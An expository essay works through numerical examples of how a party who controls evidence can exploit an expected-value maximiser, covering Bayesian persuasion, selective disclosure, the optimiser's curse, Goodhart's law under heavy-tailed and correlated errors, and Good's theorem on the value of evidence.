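# How adversaries who control the evidence can exploit agents that maximise expected value, and how this relates to Goodhart's law

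## Expected value, evidence and exploitation

Expected-value maximisation is a rule for choosing between options whose outcomes are uncertain. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the products, then picks the option with the highest total. The agent has to estimate the probabilities from evidence, which often comes from somebody with a stake in the choice, such as a salesman, a lobbyist or a prosecutor. If that person can decide what the agent sees, he may be able to raise an option's estimated value without making the option any better.

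Such a person is an adversary here because his aims differ from the agent's and he has some control over the evidence. He need not lie or wish anyone harm. He exploits the agent when he uses that control to make it choose, by its own decision rule, what serves him at the agent's expense.

### Expected value

The expected value of an act A is the sum, over every possible outcome o, of P(o given A) × V(o), where P is a probability and V is a number for how good the outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calls this expected utility and stresses that the values need not be monetary or selfish. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* gives a simple example, in which a fair coin pays $6 on heads and costs $4 on tails. Taking the bet is worth 3 − 2 = 1 dollar on average and refusing is worth nothing, so the agent takes the bet.

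Expected value depends on how much better one outcome is than another, not only on which is better. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker decides whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has value 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected value of 5, and leaving it has 4. Changing the three values to 4, 2 and 8 keeps their order but makes leaving the umbrella better, by 4.4 to 4. An adversary can therefore target either the probability of an outcome or the size of its payoff.

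The usual practical argument for the rule is that the average result of a long run of similar bets settles near the expected value. A second encyclopedia entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), subtitled *Rivals to Expected Utility*, describes it as the prevailing theory of how to pursue one's ends rationally. The entry also lists four standing challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that cannot readily be compared, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion. Of these, unbounded value gives an adversary the most opportunity to exploit the rule.

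### Updating on evidence

Suppose a seller offers closed boxes at a price of 1. A full box is worth 10 to the buyer, and an empty one is worth nothing. If p is her probability that a box is full, buying has an expected value of 10p − 1 and walking away has an expected value of 0, so she buys when p exceeds 0.1. The seller wants to sell every box, full or empty, and he controls what she sees before she decides.

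Her prior is the probability she gives to a box being full before she sees any evidence. If she knows that 50 boxes in every thousand are full, her prior is 0.05. Buying then has an expected value of −0.5, so she keeps her money.

Now the seller produces a scanner that lights green for 90 per cent of full boxes and 30 per cent of empty ones. He scans a box once and the light goes green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the standard way to respond, which philosophers call conditionalization: drop every possibility that the evidence rules out, and scale up the rest so that they again sum to one. Out of a thousand boxes, 45 full ones and 285 empty ones would turn the light green. Drop the other 670, and 45 of the remaining 330 are full. Her posterior, the probability she holds after taking the evidence into account, is 45/330 or about 0.136. Bayes' rule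 does the same sum in one line:

P(full given green) = P(green given full) × P(full) ÷ P(green) = 0.9 × 0.05 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 0.136

Buying is now worth about 0.36, so she buys. If the light had stayed red, her posterior would have dropped to 5/670, which is under one per cent.

The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, is again 0.05. The average equals the prior for any test whose workings the agent understands, so the evidence cannot make her more confident on average. This does not fully protect her from the seller. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) points out that Bayes' rule fixes only the average of the posteriors, not their spread, and the seller's income depends on how often her posterior rises above 0.1. When a red light lowers it from 0.05 to below 0.01, he loses nothing, because she would not have bought that box anyway.

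Conditionalization also requires an agent to update on everything it has just learned. If a seller shows a buyer a green light, she learns both that the light was green and that he chose to show it to her. If she updates on the colour alone, she misapplies the rule.

The agent also needs a prior. Here a known frequency supplies it, but often there is no such frequency, and Bayesians disagree about how to choose a prior without one. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians also require it to be unbiased, which roughly means spreading probability evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason to favour some. No frequencies are known for a stranger's unheard-of promise, and in such a case two agents can both follow the rules and still respond very differently to the same evidence.

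Philosophers have an older stock example of an exploitable agent, the victim of a "Dutch book". Someone who is 75 per cent confident of a claim and 30 per cent confident of its negation will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays, so she loses $5 whatever happens. The bookmaker doesn't need to control the evidence, because he exploits the inconsistency in her probabilities. The box buyer can be exploited even though her probabilities are consistent.

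### Three powers over evidence

**Designing the test.** Suppose the seller may rebuild the scanner, but must then scan each box exactly once, in front of a buyer who knows how the new scanner works. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this kind of influence Bayesian persuasion. Their example is a prosecutor who decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full outcome. The seller sets the scanner to light green for every full box and for 46 per cent of the empty ones. Out of a thousand boxes, 50 full and 437 empty ones get a green light, so the probability that a green-lit box is full is 50/487, or 0.103, just above the buyer's threshold. He sells 487 boxes, compared with 330 using the original scanner, even though the buyer makes no mistakes.

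**Choosing which true results to show.** *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart of projected lifetime costs that favours one model. Every figure may be correct, but the customer doesn't know what other charts the salesman has and didn't show. Similarly, if the box seller gets his original scanner back, he can scan each box ten times in private and show the buyer one green result if he gets any. If the scans are independent, an empty box produces at least one green result with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. He can therefore show a real green result for all 50 full boxes and about 923 of the 950 empty ones. A buyer who thinks he scanned the box only once puts the probability that it is full at 0.136. The correct probability is 50/973, or about 0.051, barely above her prior of 0.05.

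**Making claims that cannot be checked.** The seller says that the box is full, which economists call cheap talk. If he would say this of any box, his words are equally likely whether the box is full or empty, so Bayes' rule leaves the buyer's probability that it is full at 0.05, and she doesn't buy. Such claims move a buyer only if she gives them some weight, though very little may be enough if the promised payoff is large enough, as in the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging.

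*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) combines all three powers in one laboratory game. A sender learns which of two states is true and wants the receiver to take a "high" action. A rational receiver takes it only when her posterior passes a threshold, as the box buyer does. The experimenters varied whether the sender could misreport the state or only withhold it, and the probability that she would be bound by a reporting plan she had announced before learning the state. With no binding, the game is cheap talk if the sender can misreport and disclosure if she can only withhold. With full binding, it is Bayesian persuasion.

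The theory predicts that binding senders to a plan makes those who could otherwise lie reveal more, and those who could only withhold reveal less. Average behaviour followed both predictions. The theory also predicts that under full binding, the freedom to misreport makes no difference to how much the receiver learns, but senders conveyed more when they could not misreport. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to people who played as though no plan could bind them. They also review earlier experiments in which receivers trusted cheap talk too much and were not suspicious enough of silence, so the buyer who falls for the best of ten scans is probably realistic.

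### Three baselines for the loss

How much the buyer loses depends on whether one compares her result with what she expected to get when she chose, what she would have got with no evidence, or what she would have got with full information. With no evidence she buys nothing and ends at 0. With full information she buys the 50 full boxes in every thousand, pays 50, receives 500, and ends 450 ahead.

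| Per thousand boxes | She expects | She gets | With no evidence | With full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scanner, one scan | +120 | +120 | 0 | +450 |
| Rebuilt scanner, one scan | +13 | +13 | 0 | +450 |
| Best of ten scans, buyer unaware | +354 | −473 | 0 | +450 |

With the rebuilt scanner, she did as well as she expected, 13 better than she would have done with no evidence, and 437 worse than she would have done with full information. Two people may agree on every number in the row but disagree about whether she came out ahead or the seller fleeced her, because they are using different comparisons.

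Each baseline has a weakness. Comparing the outcome with her expectations measures how wrong she was rather than how badly she did, and an agent who expects little will rarely fall short of her expectations even when she does badly. Full information is a demanding standard, because where nobody could have supplied it, part of the "loss" comes from ordinary ignorance that the adversary did not cause. The no-evidence baseline is closest to the everyday question of whether she would have been better off never meeting him, and Kamenica and Gentzkow measure the sender's gain from the same starting point. A well-informed agent is also safest on this baseline. If the price is fixed and she correctly understands how the evidence arose, she cannot on average do worse than she would with no evidence, because she can always ignore it. The ten private scans get her below zero only because she misunderstands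 how the green light came about. Any verdict on whether an agent has been exploited, including in the more elaborate cases that follow, depends on the baseline used.

### The estimate as a target

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had picked. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls telling a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is put on it "for control purposes". He says he meant it as a humorous aside and based it on only limited observation.

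The best-known version is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities. According to FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, she was referring to examination performance. McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin. The social scientist Donald Campbell had made a similar point about social indicators, arguably before Goodhart.

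*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) states explicitly that the law covers even genuine regularities, when these rest on the institutions in force while the data were collected. In Goodhart's own explanation, a target gives the people it controls a reason to change their behaviour to meet it, and gives the authorities a reason to overlook manipulated figures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants, including an adversarial one in which an agent with different goals causes the regularity to collapse.

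An expected-value maximiser relies on its own measure, an estimate of what each option is worth. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes most optimisation as picking whatever scores highest under some function. It discusses AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, which picks actions that lead to high expected reward across all the computable environments it might be in. An adversary who wants such an agent to pick a certain option has to make that option score highest. He can improve the option or manipulate the evidence that feeds the score, and manipulating the evidence is often easier. The box seller, for example, could fill more boxes, but scanning the empty ones ten times costs him less.

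That makes the agent's estimate a target in Strathern's sense. When each box was scanned once, 136 in every thousand boxes that got a green light were full. This regularity was real, but it depended on there being only one scan. Once the seller scans each box ten times and shows the best result, the figure falls to 51 in a thousand, while the buyer's estimate stays the same. With the rebuilt scanner, by contrast, the buyer knows what a green light now means, so her estimate is still right on average. The seller profits by choosing a test that raises her estimate just above the point at which she buys, as often as he can.

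## Why the option with the highest estimate tends to disappoint

An agent's estimates can mislead it even when nobody tampers with the evidence. Suppose a buyer has ten sealed boxes to choose from and an honest appraisal of each. The appraisers guess too high as often as too low, so each estimate is right on average. If she picks the box with the highest appraisal, she will usually find less in it than she expected, because the highest of ten appraisals is probably one that was too high.

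The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this tendency the optimiser's curse in a 2006 paper. They used an option's "true value" to mean the expected value an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. That full calculation would cost millions, while a real study might cost $50,000 and give only a noisy estimate.

### The size of the disappointment

Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) works through Smith and Winkler's simplest case, in which three options all have a true value of zero. The errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is then 0.85 on average, but the agent who picks that option gets 0. If the errors had a standard deviation of $100, the agent would get $85 less than it expected, on average.

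The figure for any number of options n comes from one integral. Let F(v) be the probability that a single estimate falls below v, and f(v) its density. All n estimates fall below v with probability F(v)ⁿ, so the mean of the highest is

∫ v × n × F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ × f(v) dv

| Number of options | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess of the highest estimate, in standard deviations | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 2.51 |

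The curse does not depend on the bell curve. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value, and compare the option the agent chose with the one that is really best:

V(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(chosen) − μ(best) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than the best one, and the second holds because the agent chose the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimate of the best option, like all the others, is unbiased. The agent's disappointment, on the left-hand side, therefore averages zero or more.

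Average disappointment is greatest when the options have equal true values. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their 2006 paper gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When the gaps are one standard deviation, the agent picks the best option 73 per cent of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. When the gaps are two standard deviations, it picks the best option 92 per cent of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.21. Because of a mistake in the simulation, the 2006 paper reported average disappointments of only 0.22 and 0.05, so it made disappointment appear to shrink faster than it does as the gaps widen.

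Errors that the estimates share cause less disappointment. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the higher estimate is too high by 0.5 on average. If both estimates rest on the same mistaken figure, they are either both too high or both too low, and the average error is zero.

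A closely related effect in auctions is the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of the evidence. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids totalled $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

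A disappointed agent may have chosen as well as she could and merely expected too much, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026). When all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest one is still the best choice. Her optimism harms her only if it leads her to overpay or to choose a gamble over something safe.

Unequal reliability is worse, because it can change which option she picks. The entry *Goodhart's Curse* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five would lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. An agent who picks the highest estimate takes one of the bad actions about 90 per cent of the time. On average, she expects to gain nearly $100 but loses about $17.

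### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as a piece of evidence about the true value and combine it with a prior. Suppose that, before any study, the agent thinks an option's true value μ follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ² (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). The study yields an estimate V whose error has mean zero and variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of μ is proportional to the prior density times the probability of seeing V if μ were the true value:

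exp[−(μ − m)² ÷ 2τ²] × exp[−(V − μ)² ÷ 2σ²]

Multiplying out the squares and collecting the terms in μ gives another normal distribution, with mean

(m/τ² + V/σ²) ÷ (1/τ² + 1/σ²)

This is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. The estimate's share of the weight is τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²). If true values vary as much as the errors do, the agent should move halfway from her prior to the estimate. If the errors have ten times the standard deviation of the true values, the estimate's share is only 1/101.

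Suppose the agent in Arbital's example has a prior with mean $0 and standard deviation $20, and uses it to correct her estimates. The precise estimates keep 99 per cent of their value, so $12 becomes $11.90. The noisy ones keep less than 4 per cent, so $96 becomes $3.70. With this correction, she picks a bad action less than once in a hundred tries. When all the estimates are equally reliable and share a prior, the correction shrinks them by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged, but she can still use it to decide how much to pay.

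The correction removes the predictable disappointment because it changes what the agent averages over. The original estimates are unbiased for a given true value, so studies of an option worth 10 average 10. But the agent knows only the estimates, so she needs a figure that is right on average given those, which is by definition the posterior mean. Her choice depends only on estimates she has already taken into account, so learning which option came top gives her no new information, and the winner's corrected value is also right on average.

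An agent who holds the correct posterior for every option therefore never suffers from the curse. The curse affects agents who treat a study's result as an expected value. The buyer in the scanner example avoided that mistake by combining the green light with her prior.

### Wrong priors and wrong error models

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, by Luke Muehlhauser, calls the remedy "rather straightforward". The algebra is simple, but the agent has to know m, τ and σ, and errors in those values weaken the guarantee.

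Arbital objects that a search over a wide enough range of options will tend to select for whatever flaws the prior or the error estimates contain. For example, suppose a hundred options have true values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, so the right correction is to halve each estimate. For one option, however, the error's standard deviation is really 10, and the analyst, believing it to be 1, halves that estimate too. That option comes top in about 36 per cent of searches. When it does, its corrected value averages about 5 and its true value about 0.1, whereas a typical winner from the other ninety-nine is worth about 1.8. In a search of ten thousand options with the same share of misjudged ones, a misjudged option wins practically every time. The correction therefore fails on the option the agent chooses, even though it works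 on average across all the options.

A second objection is that the numbers the correction needs often don't exist. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) is by a former analyst at GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness. He accepts that the correction may work very well for someone with a long record of past estimates and their measured results, but charities mostly have no such record. GiveWell's case for treating parasitic worms, for instance, rested heavily on follow-ups to a single study. He thinks that when people have to invent the prior, the Bayesian correction is a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple procedure that needs something nobody has. If asked for the chance of some revolutionary technology arriving in his lifetime, he might say 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, then settle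 on 1 in 1,000, and each figure would lead to a different decision.

Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, has used the same correction against Pascal's mugging. He prefers to take his prior from intuition because he thinks his brain draws on far more information than he could write down. Coverage Critic replies that this may be sensible but is ordinary critical thinking, and that calling it a Bayesian adjustment makes it sound more precise than it is.

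The objection has much less force where data are plentiful. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, apply the idea to online experiments at Meta, which launches the changes that do best in tests. Because of this selection, the measured effects of those changes are too high. Their method learns the prior from the data and adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment. It reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when the data substantially violated its assumptions. They designed it to tolerate such violations because, as Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in an earlier version of the paper, selecting winners arguably makes a Bayesian analysis especially sensitive to its prior. An agent can probably trust the correction if it has thousands of comparable past cases, but if it faces a novel option, its prior is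 a guess.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Even with the right variances, the formula above can go badly wrong, because it also assumes that errors follow a bell curve, where very large errors are so rare that they hardly matter. Many real quantities have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. A common kind is the power law, where that probability might fall like 1/x³.

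The tail matters because it determines the most likely explanation for a very high estimate. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* models an estimate as true value plus independent error and analyses how that sum can become very large. If both parts are standard normal and the sum is 6, a value of 3 with an error of 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 6, so a high estimate still indicates a good option. If each part instead exceeds x with probability 1/x³, the chance that both exceed 30 is one in 729 million, while the chance that the error alone exceeds 60 is one in 216,000. A large sum is then much more likely to come from one extreme draw than from two moderately large ones, and if true values have lighter tails than errors, the extreme draw is nearly always an error.

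El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model selection with M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the true goal and ξ is an error independent of G. They keep only the options with the highest M and examine what happens as the cut-off rises. When G and ξ are both normally distributed, the correlation between M and G among the remaining options falls to zero, but extremely slowly. When G lies between 0 and 1 and ξ is exponentially distributed, the average G of the remaining options rises and then levels off, so further selection neither helps nor harms.

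With a power-law error and the same bounded goal, the average goal rises at first as selection tightens, then drops sharply and returns to its value without selection. Along the way, M and G become negatively correlated among the top options. A poor option needs a larger error than a good one to pass the cut-off, and under a power law the expected overshoot grows in proportion to the error needed. So the poor options that pass tend to do so by a wider margin and rank above the good ones.

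For small errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that an agent may do harm by selecting a smaller top fraction of options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal across all options. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent. To select the top 1 per cent safely, the agent would need a correlation of 0.99995. However, the result depends on whether the errors or the true values have the thicker tail. If the true values have a sufficiently thicker power-law tail, a very high estimate is excellent evidence of a very good option.

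In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the result of selection similarly depends on the error's tail in the limit of extreme selection. If the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the selected options are worth no more on average than options picked at random. If the error is independent but its tail is light enough, and value has no ceiling, the average value of the selected options grows without limit. They also examined two reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training, and found the scores broadly consistent with light tails.

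This means that the agent can't correct every estimate by the same proportion. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1, and so do 99 per cent of the errors, but the other 1 per cent are blunders with a standard deviation of 100, which roughly imitates a heavy tail. The agent should cut an estimate of 2 to about 1. An estimate of 10 is almost certainly a blunder, and she should cut it to about 0.001. If she halves every estimate, she values that option at 5. Beyond a certain point, a higher estimate should lower her valuation of the option.

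### Errors linked to value

All these results except the curse itself assume that an option's error has nothing to do with its value. The assumption also limits the damage, since with independent errors even the most extreme selection does no worse on average than a random pick. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it. They sort the possible outcomes by what happens as selection on the measure becomes extreme:

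| Outcome | What happens under extreme selection |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The measure stays informative, and the goal reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The measure stops being informative among the top options, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | The average goal stays below its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

In 2024, El-Mhamdi and Hoang called Goodhart's law "strong" when the error follows a power law and the goal is bounded, because the measure becomes negatively correlated with the goal. In the newer scheme this case counts as weak, because the goal falls back only to its ordinary average.

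When goal and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average goal among options scoring above a high threshold t is roughly t × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c). With no covariance this is a ÷ (a + b) times t, the same weight as in the Bayesian correction. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if the goal varies more than the error, the outcome stays benign whatever the covariance. If the error varies more, the outcome can be harmful. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, the fraction is −0.25, so the higher an option scores, the worse it tends to be. Harm can therefore occur without heavy tails if the worst options tend to have the largest errors in their favour.

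In their heavy-tailed example, the goal is never negative, and options with a low goal value tend to have large errors. Selecting on the measure drives the goal to zero, its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of the pattern for independent errors. This single constructed case is enough to show that an agent can't judge the danger from the tail alone. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already built a worse case, in which selection makes the average goal fall without limit. Its errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but they have thicker tails for worse options.

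### Errors that someone chooses

Majka and El-Mhamdi note that they considered no malicious player. An adversary ties error to value much more closely, because he adds the error where it serves him. If ten boxes are equally good and the appraisals err at random, each seller's box has a one in ten chance of ranking first. A seller who can add four standard deviations to his own appraisal will win nearly every time, and he has most reason to do so when his box is empty. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* raises the same problem with judging written proposals, where an expert's rating may be a good guide until a proposal contains skilled manipulation, and the error then looks nothing like independent noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang ask whether bad actors could plant data that makes the error's tail heavier. Such manipulation falls under the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

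A correction fitted to random errors fails against a seller who knows it, even if it was accurate when the agent fitted it. Suppose an agent with a prior mean of zero has learned from years of honest appraisals to halve every estimate. If a box's honest appraisal is 10, she would value it at 5. A seller who knows her rule claims 20, so she values the box at 10. If she starts dividing by four, he claims 40. Her past data can't correct for this because it came from appraisers who had no reason to care how she used their figures.

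She could undo the inflation if every seller inflated by the same known amount. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model the harder case, in which people differ in how easily they can game a measure. A claim of 20 may come from an honest seller whose box is worth 20 or from a practised one whose box is worth 10, and no single correction is right for both. In their model people lose something by gaming the measure, so they do less of it when the agent gives the measure less weight. A seller who loses nothing by inflating his claims can offset any fixed weight greater than zero by claiming more.

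## Manipulating an agent that knows how the evidence was produced

The seller with the rebuilt scanner sold 487 boxes in a thousand to a buyer who knew how the scanner worked and made no mistakes. The prosecutor and judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example are in the same position, and the numbers there are simple enough to work out how much a sender can gain this way and what limits that gain.

### The prosecutor and the judge

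A judge must convict or acquit each defendant. She gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so for her, convicting an innocent person is as bad as freeing a guilty one. She therefore convicts when the probability of guilt is above 0.5 and acquits when it is below. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she convicts, as the prosecutor prefers. He gets 1 for every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty.

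With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the prosecutor orders an investigation that always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30 per cent. He does best with a test that flags every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, so half of the people it flags are guilty:

P(guilty given flag) = 1 × 0.3 ÷ (1 × 0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

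The judge convicts all 60, even though she knows that 70 of the 100 defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the test to get as many convictions as possible. Given what she knows, acquitting a flagged defendant is no better than convicting him.

The prosecutor flags every guilty defendant, because each one adds a conviction and makes the flag more convincing. He also flags innocent defendants, until the flag is only just convincing enough for the judge to convict. If he flagged half of the innocent defendants, the posterior probability of guilt would drop to 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46, and the judge would convict nobody.

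| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Just verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's best test | 60 | 70 |
| Full information | 30 | 100 |

The prosecutor gets all the benefit of the evidence. The judge is right in 70 of 100 cases with or without his test, so it leaves her no worse off, but with full information she would reach 30 more correct verdicts. The test changes her mistakes from freeing 30 guilty people to convicting 30 innocent ones. Those 30 innocent defendants clearly lose, and their interests count only as much as the judge values them.

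The test is worthless to the judge because the prosecutor leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting after a flag. Without a flag, acquitting is better, so she could ignore the test and acquit everyone at no loss. The same is true whenever an agent has two options and the sender can make her exactly indifferent between them.

Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, applies the model to speed traps. Suppose ten police officers each patrol one mile of a 100-mile road, speeding is worth $20 a mile to a driver, and the fine is $100. If the officers pick their miles at random, the expected fine is $10 a mile and drivers speed everywhere. If they always patrol the same ten miles, drivers slow down only there. But if they announce that they will pick ten miles at random from a particular 50, the expected fine on those 50 is $20 a mile, just enough to deter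 speeding on all of them. A driver who covers the whole road gains $1,000 from speeding, net of expected fines, whether the officers pick from all 100 miles or only the announced 50. If she knew where the officers were, she would gain $1,800.

### When a sender gains

The judge's posteriors must average to her prior: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. This constraint alone limits the prosecutor to 60 convictions in 100, because if the judge's posterior were 0.5 or more in over 60 per cent of cases, the average would exceed 0.3. When there are only two possibilities, such as guilt and innocence, a sender can raise the posterior to a given threshold in at most a fraction of cases equal to the prior divided by the threshold. For the box buyer, that fraction is 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.5, or 500 boxes in a thousand. The seller sold 487 because he made buying slightly better for her than not buying.

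Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule imposes no other limit. For any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some test produces it, and rearranging Bayes' rule gives the design:

P(result given state) = P(state given result) × P(result) ÷ P(state)

For a flag and an innocent defendant, this is 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 3/7.

A graph shows when a sender can use this freedom. The horizontal axis is the judge's probability of guilt, and the vertical axis is the prosecutor's payoff, which is 0 for every probability below 0.5 and 1 from there on. With no test, the judge stays at 0.3 and the prosecutor's payoff is 0. A test with two results moves her to one of two probabilities, one on each side of 0.3. The prosecutor's average payoff is then the height at 0.3 of the straight line joining the points on the graph at those two probabilities. The best line runs from a payoff of 0 at probability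 0 to a payoff of 1 at probability 0.5, and its height at 0.3 is 0.6.

Finding the best line for every prior gives a second graph, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the prior goes from 0 to 0.5 and then stays at 1. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this second graph the concave closure. The sender gains wherever it lies above the original graph, which here is at every prior between 0 and 0.5. At higher priors the judge convicts anyway, so the prosecutor would rather she saw no evidence.

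The prosecutor gains because his payoff graph has a step. Suppose the judge instead set a sentence of ten years multiplied by the probability of guilt, and the prosecutor wanted the longest sentences he could get. The graph would then be a straight line, and the average sentence would be three years whatever test he designed. If the graph curves so that a line joining any two points on it lies below it, any evidence hurts the sender, so he reveals nothing. If it curves so that these lines lie above it, he reveals everything.

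An expected-value maximiser with finitely many options switches abruptly between them as its beliefs change, because it chooses only the best option, even when another is almost as good. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender facing such an agent gains at almost every prior, provided there is some information he would share if he had it. His gain may become very small as the number of options grows.

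### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free evidence can never lower the expected value of a decision, as the agent estimates it before seeing the evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The proof compares choosing now with choosing after seeing a result. If the agent chooses now, she has to pick one act for all the results that might have come up, and her expected value is

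the maximum, over acts, of Σ P(result) × EV(act given result)

If she waits, she can pick the best act for each result:

Σ P(result) × the maximum, over acts, of EV(act given result)

The second figure cannot be smaller, because she can always pick the same act after every result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare her to a government that wants to maximise total income, which does at least as well by choosing the best tax regime for each American state as by imposing one regime on the whole country. For the judge, both figures are 0.7. Evidence raises the expected value only if some result would make her strictly prefer a different act, and no result of the prosecutor's test would.

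A sender who can only design tests therefore cannot push an agent below what she expects to get with no evidence, as long as Good's assumptions hold:

- The evidence costs her nothing in money, time or missed opportunities.
- Looking at it changes neither the payoffs nor the facts they depend on.
- She has precise probabilities and maximises expected value.
- She updates by conditionalization, and knows beforehand that she will update and choose in this way.
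- The possible results exclude one another, and she learns exactly which one occurred.

Each of these can fail. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who would spoil the novel by first finding out who the villain is. An adversary who knows that an agent will look at the evidence can also make looking harmful to the agent by changing his offer accordingly.

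Ahmed and Salow show what can happen to an agent who does not maximise expected value. Suppose someone draws a ticket numbered from 1 to 100. Many people prefer a gamble that pays $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and nothing otherwise to one that pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 11 and nothing otherwise. Many of the same people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and $1 million on the rest. No expected-value maximiser can have both preferences, because the choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice both options pay the same on those tickets.

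Suppose a bookmaker offers to tell such a person, before she chooses, whether the number is above 11. If the number is 11 or lower, both choices become the same choice, between $1 million for certain and a ten in eleven chance of $5 million. If she would then gamble, she would give up the certain million she prefers now, so she will pay the bookmaker a dollar not to tell her. He exploits her by offering her free, accurate evidence, which he could not do to an agent who met Good's assumptions.

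The assumption about results may fail even in ordinary perception. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose hand can point in 60 directions, and an observer who can see its position only to within one step. If it points at 53, she learns that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she becomes 67 per cent confident that the number is even. The same happens at every position, so looking always makes her favour the wrong answer. If she were offered bets on odd and on even, each costing 60 cents and paying $1 if it won, she would buy neither before looking and the losing one afterwards. She can't correct for this because she doesn't know exactly what her evidence is. If she knew that it was "52 to 54", she could work out that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow accept that philosophers dispute this account of perception, but they think the dispute is enough to show that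 Good's theorem is not a platitude.

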